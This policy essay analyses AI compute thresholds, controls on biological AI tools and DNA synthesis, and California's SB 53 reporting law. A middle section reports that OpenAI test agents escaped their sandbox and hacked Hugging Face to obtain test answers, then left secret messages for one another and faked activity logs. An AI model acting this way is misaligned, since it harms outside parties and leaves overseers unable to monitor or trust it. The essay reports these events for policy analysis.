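Moonshot voluntarily removed knowledge instead of relying on refusals. Its reason is clear from tests of the earlier K3 by British and American government institutes. K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Controls on data, access and DNA synthesis

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting the most dangerous biological data before developers can train on it. They sort data into five levels, from the lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, to the highest, which covers data that could teach a model how to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. Approved scientists could work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave it.

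Such a rule would leave most biological data unrestricted. In UniProtKB, a major protein database, only about 2% of entries are viral, according to Epoch AI, and only some of those come from known pathogens. Unlike a compute threshold, the rule would work against small models as well as large ones. But it would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It would also work only if models need the restricted data to gain dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if models could generalize widely from unrestricted data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) adds the objection that restricting public data could slow science.

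Access controls apply to the finished model. NTI proposes that developers match access to a tool's level of risk and verify that users have a legitimate purpose. EvolutionaryScale already keeps only the two larger ESM3 models on its own servers. Such controls cannot recall the Red tools that are already open source, and few developers seem to have adopted any safeguards. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that 3% of 375 biological tools have them.

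DNA synthesis companies offer a later point of control, since they make physical DNA to order. They can check both the customer and the requested sequence without knowing which model, if any, the customer used, so a design from a small model gets the same check as one from a large model. However, Zakaria describes Microsoft research that found some AI-generated sequences could get past existing checks, which led to improved detection methods. Screening also has no equivalent for hacking, where a model's output can do damage without anyone making a physical product.

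A compute threshold is still easier to apply than any of these because it requires only a number, not judgments about data, users or sequences. If a separate biological threshold of 10^23 operations applied to research institutes as well as companies, a government could learn about the next ESM3 or Evo 2 early enough to discuss its training data and release. But the threshold would miss the many specialized tools that use less compute. Controls on data and DNA synthesis look more promising for those tools because they don't depend on anyone finding the tool first.

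### What would count as evidence of uplift

The main gap in the evidence is about uplift, meaning whether these tools let people do dangerous things they could not otherwise do. A useful trial would compare four groups working on harmless stand-in tasks, all with ordinary software and web search. One group would have nothing else, one would also have biological tools, one would also have a general AI agent, and one would have both. Each group should include novices and trained biologists, and the results for novices and biologists should be reported separately. The tasks would have to include practical work, because the argument about laboratories concerns what happens after a user has a design.

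If novices with both kinds of AI performed nearly as well as biologists with neither, the argument that these tools require experts would largely fail. If only the biologists improved, the danger would be real but limited to far fewer people, and checks on users would make more sense than broad limits on models. If neither novices nor biologists improved, and the trial was large enough to detect a meaningful difference, governments would have little reason to restrict the current tools. The trial would need 800 participants to have 100 in each combination of group and experience, so a government would probably have to pay for it.

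To judge whether a compute threshold is worth having, researchers also need to compare small and large versions of the same tool, such as ESM3's three sizes. If nearly all the uplift came from the largest version, a biological threshold could cover most of the risk. If the 1.4-billion-parameter version gave almost as much uplift as the largest, even a threshold of 10^23 would be too high. For hacking, independent researchers could run a cheaper test by retraining K3.1 Pro under secure conditions and measuring how much compute it takes to recover the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed.

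## The Hugging Face breach and the limits of California's law

California's SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the agents had left their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers.

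Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, but models still in testing had attacked an outside company.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

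"Threshold" here could mean the seriousness of the incident or the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Snow's office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident, which suggests Snow meant seriousness.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, also trace the gap to the definition of an incident. They note that California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident with four categories, three of which require actual harm.

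| Category of incident | Why it may not cover the breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | The agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The harm was far smaller |
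| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The breach may not meet all the conditions attached to this category |

The deception category requires no harm, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the breach may meet some of these requirements but doubt that it meets them all.

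When they wrote in July, no public account addressed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later evidence makes deception much more likely. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated the breach and published a report in late August. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly direct way to get around monitoring. Snow spoke before that report came out.

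Sources disagree about whether the breach falls under the law's exception for evaluations. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself.

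Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in capability raise the potential harm from AI agents, and that a breach with no injuries and little financial loss is far from mass casualties. But about 700 agents joined an attack on a real company that nobody had told them to carry out, which is relevant because the law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among its catastrophic risks. A company could reasonably argue either way, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it need not report.

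This condition also undermines the purpose of reporting. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe prompt incident reports as a way for the government to monitor and respond to dangerous new capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But a developer has to report deception only if the incident already demonstrates increased risk, and officials may be unable to judge whether it does without the report.

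Even a mandatory report might have added little in this case. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The report would have gone to the state, not the public. A 15-day reporting period starting on July 16 would have ended on July 31, ten days after OpenAI's public disclosure.

Voluntary disclosure is less reliable when the victim doesn't publicize the attack first. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Nobody had disclosed the incident before, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it either.

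Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm. More generally, they want reporting to depend on whether an event would change how the government or the public understands the risks, for example by revealing an unexpected hacking ability or a security failure. They would also let agencies refine the rules and investigate serious incidents. To limit the burden on companies, a developer could first send a short notice, then a full report once it had dealt with the problem. Their article does not discuss the compute threshold.

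### McCandlish's explanation

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his December 4 post. He attributes this conclusion to the review of AI safety law that California published in November. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

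The threshold does affect incident reporting, because all four categories concern frontier models. If neither of OpenAI's models had passed 10^26 operations, the company would have had no duty to report the breach, even if the agents had clearly deceived it. If both had passed that level, the threshold would not have affected whether the company had to report.

McCandlish's post does not show which of these is true. He acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he does not know directly how much compute OpenAI used. Anthropic's disclosure about its own models shows only that a leading model can fall below the threshold.

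### What California's review recommends

Newsom ordered the review in Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, two months after the breach became public. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, says Newsom used the order to ask state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside AI companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

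The Governor of California's press release says the report followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It lists these main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for containing or shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
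- The state should have the power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Wider incident reporting would address the gap that Arnold and Llerena describe, and standards for all AI companies would close the one that McCandlish describes, at least where those standards are concerned. None of the recommendations is a new compute threshold. Because they would change both parts of the law, it is not clear from them which part kept the breach from being reportable.

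Taken literally, the phrase "all AI companies" would also require independent testing for a start-up that spent less on its training run than the tests would cost. The press release also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models". If the legislature limits some duties to those models, it will still have to define "powerful".

These are recommendations, and SB 53 has not changed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put the recommendations into effect. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds vote. A bill passed in 2027 without that majority would therefore normally apply from January 2028.

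### OpenAI's request

On August 21, a month after disclosing its role in the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

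The monitoring requirement fits the breach closely, because the agents broke into another company's computers during an evaluation. It would apply before release, whether or not anyone was hurt. But monitoring alone would not inform the state, so the legislature would also have to require developers to report what they found.

Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller developers would find such costs harder to bear. In 2025, OpenAI similarly warned Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb compliance costs that large ones could.

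Kimura's objection depends on which companies the new duties would cover. If those duties applied only to SB 53's large frontier developers, which have revenues above $500 million, most start-ups would be exempt. Neither the monitoring nor the cybersecurity proposal would change the compute threshold, so if OpenAI's models were below it, new duties limited to frontier models would not have covered them.

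### The missing compute figures

OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of either GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model. The models' hacking ability does not show whether training them took more than 10^26 operations, since some of Anthropic's leading models took fewer.

SB 53 also counts compute used in post-training, so the unreleased model, still in training, could have been below 10^26 operations at the time of the breach and above it by release. OpenAI would already have been a frontier developer if it intended to pass 10^26, but the unfinished model was less clearly a frontier model.

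The table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the breach under different versions of the law, assuming that the breach does not meet the current definition of a critical safety incident but would meet a wider one.

| Training compute of the models | Current law | Threshold lowered to 10^25 | Wider definition of an incident | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
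| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Below 10^25 | No | No | No | No |

On this assumption, lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposes, would be enough only if the breach already met the deception category and the models were between 10^25 and 10^26. The evidence of faked logs makes that category more plausible than it looked in July, so McCandlish could still be right. If one model was above 10^26 and the other below, the answer could depend on which one faked the logs.

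Newsom vetoed another bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the breach, citing the several ways the state could have triggered it. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so it would also have excluded OpenAI's models if they fell below 10^26 operations.

According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The breach is weak evidence for this concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading model from one of the largest AI companies. If training it took fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold is too high to cover some frontier models, but a start-up's much smaller model might still be harmless.

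California could check both models against the compute threshold without making OpenAI publish its figures. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach, and his office could ask for each model's total training compute as of the day the agents broke into Hugging Face. It could then publish only whether each total was above or below 10^26. If both were above, the compute threshold was not a reason the breach fell outside the reporting requirement.

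## How thresholds can be revised

Two trends are making fixed compute thresholds out of date. Better training methods reduce the compute that a dangerous ability requires, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But cheaper and more plentiful chips let more developers train large models, many of them harmless, which is a reason to raise it.

The two corrections can soon lead to very different thresholds. Suppose a regulator starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations and wants to keep covering the same abilities. If the compute those abilities require falls sixfold per year, the threshold has to drop to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. To keep covering about the same number of models instead, the regulator has to raise the threshold as fast as the largest training runs grow. If they grow fourfold per year, the threshold has to reach 1.6 × 10^27 after two years, which is nearly 600 times the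 threshold for covering the same abilities.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* generally approves of SB 53 but warns that a static threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful as older ones, while still flagging the older, inefficient ones. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) accepts that any threshold will eventually become obsolete, and concludes that lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update and should update them regularly.

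### How many models will cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected the world's total AI computing. Training compute had grown 6.3-fold per year from 2017 to 2023, while a detailed forecast based on chip supply and use gave 3.4-fold. They weighted the lower figure three times as heavily, which gave a central rate of about 4.1-fold per year.

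They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes using a pattern that had been fairly stable since 2017. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations. Models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of that year's training compute, or 1.22 × 10^26 operations. These 11 models averaged about 1.1 × 10^25 operations each.

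The forecast also depends on the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run, which Kumar and Manning varied from 5% to 50%. For each size range, their program drew models at random until it had used up the compute available. They ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Year | Above 10^25, total to date | Above 10^26, total to date | Above 10^27, total to date | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
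|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 operations. The median forecast is for about as many models above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and above 10^27 at the end of 2028. A regulator would therefore have to raise its threshold tenfold every two years to keep its list at about two dozen models.

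A threshold tied to the largest training run needs no such adjustment. The number of new models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute stays at about 15 per year, while the number trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rises from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar figures by a different method. It first estimated the size of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers would release each year and how their training runs would compare in size with the largest. The results depend heavily on investment.

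| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The two median forecasts for the end of 2026, 24 and about 30, are close. But both studies used Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they would share any errors in it. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within their 90% ranges. This test is weaker because they had fitted the method to data from those same years.

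The counts may be too low because the database leaves out many less prominent models. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 operations, and only 156 of them counted as notable. Epoch AI also treats a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once, while a law might count them separately. But the counts may also be too high, since some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or the United States. The counts above 10^26 may be too high for another reason, if outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute as they did Anthropic's.

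These forecasts show how much work a threshold would create, but not how many of the covered models would be dangerous. If half of the 165 models above 10^25 FLOP could help someone attack a power grid, governments would have reason to hire more staff. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules.

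### Who decides, and how fast

The table compares six ways to set or revise a threshold. Some are in use and others are only possibilities.

| Procedure | Who decides | Speed | Predictability for developers | Main weakness to capture or gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in a statute | Legislature | Usually a year or more | High | Companies can lobby against any change, or train just below the number |
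| Delegated act (EU) | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Several months | Medium | Lobbying can focus on one institution |
| Yearly recommendation (California) | Department of Technology advises, legislature decides | About a year after the advice | High | Companies can lobby both bodies |
| Automatic schedule | Legislature, once | Immediate on each set date | Very high | Developers can release models just before a drop |
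| Threshold tied to the largest run | Regulator, using developers' figures | Every few months | Medium | One developer's overstated figure raises the threshold for everyone |
| Low threshold plus tests or designation | Agency, one model at a time | Weeks or months per model | Low for models above the threshold | Models can underperform on tests, and officials can play favorites |

A legislature can change a statute at any time but rarely does so quickly. In California, 15 months passed between Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold in that time. The delay helps developers by letting them plan a training run without worrying that the threshold will change before the run ends, but it also lets them plan a run that stays just below the threshold.

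The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period to six. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that the Act mentions both algorithmic and hardware efficiency as grounds for a change. This gives the Commission a legal basis to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, or to raise it as better hardware puts it within reach of more companies.

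The Commission also supervises the covered models, so it has its own reason to prefer a shorter list. Erben and colleagues cited its limited capacity when they suggested raising the threshold to 10^26. An understaffed regulator could easily start treating its workload as evidence about risk. Publishing test results for models just above and just below the threshold whenever the Commission proposed a change would make that mistake harder to make.

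### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and report to the legislature, starting by January 1, 2027. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.14, the department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of three terms. Any updates should ensure that "frontier model" applies to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

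The department has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it;
- how simple it is to work out whether the law covers a given model or developer;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

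The last three criteria favor counting operations, for the reasons Heim and Koessler give. A capability test does worse on all three. It would be especially hard for outsiders to verify a test that uses classified benchmarks, as Executive Order 14409 does.

The goal set for "frontier model" is more troublesome because it isn't tied to danger. If the department has to keep the term for models at the frontier, it has good reason to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. A small model that can break into company networks may be years behind the frontier, so a definition that met this goal perfectly could still exclude it. The department could argue that the law's broader purpose of managing catastrophic risk justifies a lower threshold.

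That fits poorly with a common explanation for the review. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked the review to the possibility that efficiency gains could let developers train riskier models with fewer than 10^26 operations. It also noted that the threshold already missed DeepSeek's latest models, which federal testers had found far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar American models.

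Federal law could determine California's threshold before the department does. SB 53 directs the department to align with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as the state law's purposes allow. The draft Great American AI Act uses 10^26, according to the Center for Data Innovation, so its passage would give California a reason to keep its current threshold. If Congress adopted 10^25 instead, California would have a reason to lower it.

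The official listing, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed as of August 2026. Even if the department meets the January deadline and the legislature agrees with it, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. The Reason Foundation questions whether the department can keep up with the repeated updates a fixed threshold will need.

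The department will also have little evidence about models below the threshold. In its November 2026 report, the Carnegie Endowment lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It advises the state to build up independent evaluation and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. This is sound advice, but SB 53's required disclosures concern models above 10^26 operations. If the department relies on them for its review, it will learn almost nothing about the models the law may be missing.

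California could test models below its threshold before deciding whether to change it. Each year, the department could choose 20 models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations and ask an independent evaluator to run the same dangerous-capability tests on them as on the frontier models. The evaluator could test open-weight models without the developer's permission. If several of the 20 matched a frontier model on hacking or biology, the department would have direct evidence for lowering the threshold.

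### Automatic schedules and relative thresholds

A legislature could avoid repeated votes by writing a schedule into the law, such as a sixfold cut in the threshold every January. Developers would know each threshold years in advance, and nobody could lobby an agency to delay a change. But the legislature would have to guess the rate. After three years, a threshold that began at 10^26 would be 4.6 × 10^23, lower than the training compute of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama. If the compute needed for a given ability had actually fallen only threefold per year, the threshold should have been 3.7 × 10^24, eight times as high.

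A lower threshold is also harder to enforce against a developer that hides its training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how well governments could verify an international AI agreement as the compute needed to break it falls. As it falls, more organizations can break the agreement, so enforcement costs more. Finding hidden data centers is the first task to become impractical.

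Satellites can reliably spot facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. With that many H100s running at 40% of peak speed, a group trying to stay hidden could train a model of 10^25 operations in about a month at a site that satellites might miss. A model of 10^26 operations would take more than nine months. Domestic laws such as SB 53 depend less on satellites because they apply mainly to companies known to be developing AI.

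The opposite approach is to let the threshold rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. Extra duties would then apply to every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much training compute as the largest one.

Developers could plan around this rule because the threshold is tied to the largest training run to date, so it can only rise. A run that is below the threshold when a company plans it will still be below it when the run ends, but a company planning a run above the threshold may spend money on compliance and then turn out to be exempt.

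The rule depends on honest figures from a handful of companies, which publish very few. A developer with one very large model and several medium-sized ones would benefit from overstating the large one's training compute. If it reported 6 × 10^27 operations instead of 4 × 10^27, the threshold would rise from 4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, exempting every model between those thresholds, including its own. A secret training run would keep the threshold too low. Regulators would need to audit at least the largest run.

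Kumar and Manning say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Position matters for a model far ahead of all others, because it may have abilities that nobody has prepared to defend against. It matters much less for a familiar danger, such as help with making a nerve agent.

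### Five models under three thresholds

This example applies three compute thresholds to five invented models released over three years. The dangerous models can all break into well-defended company networks, and the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of six each year. The fixed threshold stays at 10^26 operations, the falling threshold drops by a factor of six each year, and the relative threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run at the start of each year. The compute used in the largest run grows fourfold per year.

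| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run at the start of the year | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^27 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Falling threshold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Relative threshold | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |

Each model meets the thresholds that apply in the year of its release.

| Model | Year | Training compute | Dangerous | Fixed | Falling | Relative |
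|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's flagship | 1 | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Office assistant | 2 | 1.5 × 10^26 | No | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Rival's more efficient model, equal to the flagship | 2 | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Customer-service model | 3 | 5 × 10^24 | No | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Small hacking model distilled from a larger one | 3 | 10^24 | Yes | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

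The falling threshold covers two of the three dangerous models, but also both harmless ones. The relative threshold covers neither harmless model but misses two dangerous ones. The fixed threshold misses the same two and also covers the harmless office assistant. A different set of models would change these counts but not the general pattern, because a falling threshold covers more models of every kind and a rising one covers fewer.

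The relative threshold reaches 8 × 10^26 operations in the third year. An exact copy of the first year's flagship, trained from scratch with the same compute, would then be exempt, although it could break into the same networks. Under the falling threshold, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and released in the first year would be exempt at first but above the threshold a year later. The law would have to say whether its developer must then test it, which may be impossible if the weights are already public.

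None of the three thresholds covers the distilled hacking model, because its low operation count leaves out nearly all the computing that made it capable. Requiring a test for every model above 5 × 10^23 operations would cover all five models. If the tests were accurate, the developers of the two harmless models would have no further duties.

### A low threshold with tests behind it

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter, which eases the conflict between lowering and raising a threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, because the developer of a harmless model above it has to do only one evaluation.

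The cost of evaluation still limits how low the threshold can go. If a full evaluation cost $200,000, testing the roughly 30 public models that were above 10^25 operations in spring 2025 would have cost about $6 million. Testing the 324 models above 10^23 would have cost about $65 million. At that level, regulators would need a cheaper first test and could reserve the full evaluation for models that did well on it.

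The Center for Data Innovation argues that the definition should change over time and sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 figure. The Biden Administration chose that figure when no model had crossed it, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The Center calls the cost to developers of harmless models a "compliance tax" and argues that covering the 200 or more models that Epoch AI projects for 2030 would make the rules less targeted.

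Under the think tank's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult industry on the capability-based definition and update it regularly. A federal agency could do this faster than Congress, and a single definition would spare companies tracking several. But the think tank also wants to keep the category to a relatively small number of models. If hacking ability became cheap enough to develop that 300 models had it, the agency would have to give up either the small category or the focus on dangerous capabilities.

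The companies the definition would cover have much of the expertise needed to write it. An agency that depends on them for test designs could end up with tests that make their models look safe, or tests that only their staff have the resources to run. Outside evaluators and a public record of each change would reduce that risk. A classified definition would increase it, because only the government and the companies would know what had changed.

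Designating individual models also gives officials a lot of discretion. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would have an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against abuse of that power. It also lists optional safeguards for an agency that could act against unsafe models, such as holding equally capable models to the same standards and giving developers a fast route to court. These safeguards could make decisions more predictable but also slower, which matters if a developer is about to release the model's weights publicly.

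### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, became the center of an argument about how far to lower the American threshold. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops AI models that take more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

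Anthropic says these numbers reflect its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It expects that the compute required may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The advocates' complaint was about the power to block models rather than the compute threshold.

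David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the bill's threshold in an October 17 post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

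David Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for such a law, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks replied that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models. He warned that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced systems, and that better-funded companies could absorb those costs more easily.

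Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer an exclusive level. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for a training run of that size would cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above that level will more than double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. If compute were the only condition, the law would eventually cover many ordinary companies.

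But Anthropic's framework also has a condition based on a company's revenue and research spending. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $40 million and spends $200 million on research would have no duties under it. Neither would a company with the same revenue and spending that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, though it would have duties under California's SB 53. For small companies, the June framework is therefore more lenient than California's existing law. Anthropic has also raised its revenue cutoff since *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which gave $100 million as an example.

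The objection becomes stronger over time. A start-up could pass $500 million in AI revenue within a few years, and a well-funded one could spend $1 billion on research before it had many customers. Congress could also amend the bill to drop the financial condition but keep the 10^25 compute threshold. Sacks may mean either possibility by "eventually", and the revised bill could make both less likely by tying the two conditions firmly together.

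Sacks's comparison with 10^27 looks weaker since Anthropic's disclosure of December 4. The Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. A threshold near 10^27 would exempt them, although some advanced the frontier. The largest models may well be near 10^27, but a law that covered only those would miss much of what Sacks would probably call frontier AI.

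Anthropic also has a commercial interest here. It can afford evaluators and lawyers, so rules that cover its mid-sized rivals could help it, and the financial condition determines how many of those rivals are covered. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 while keeping that condition would add only companies that are already large and whose biggest models were trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds. A congressional committee could ask AI developers for their largest training run, AI revenue and research spending, then publish how many companies the change would add now and, based on the developers' own projections, in 2028. The burden on start-ups would be a minor concern if the change added five companies, but if it added 50, Congress could raise the revenue figure and keep the lower compute threshold.
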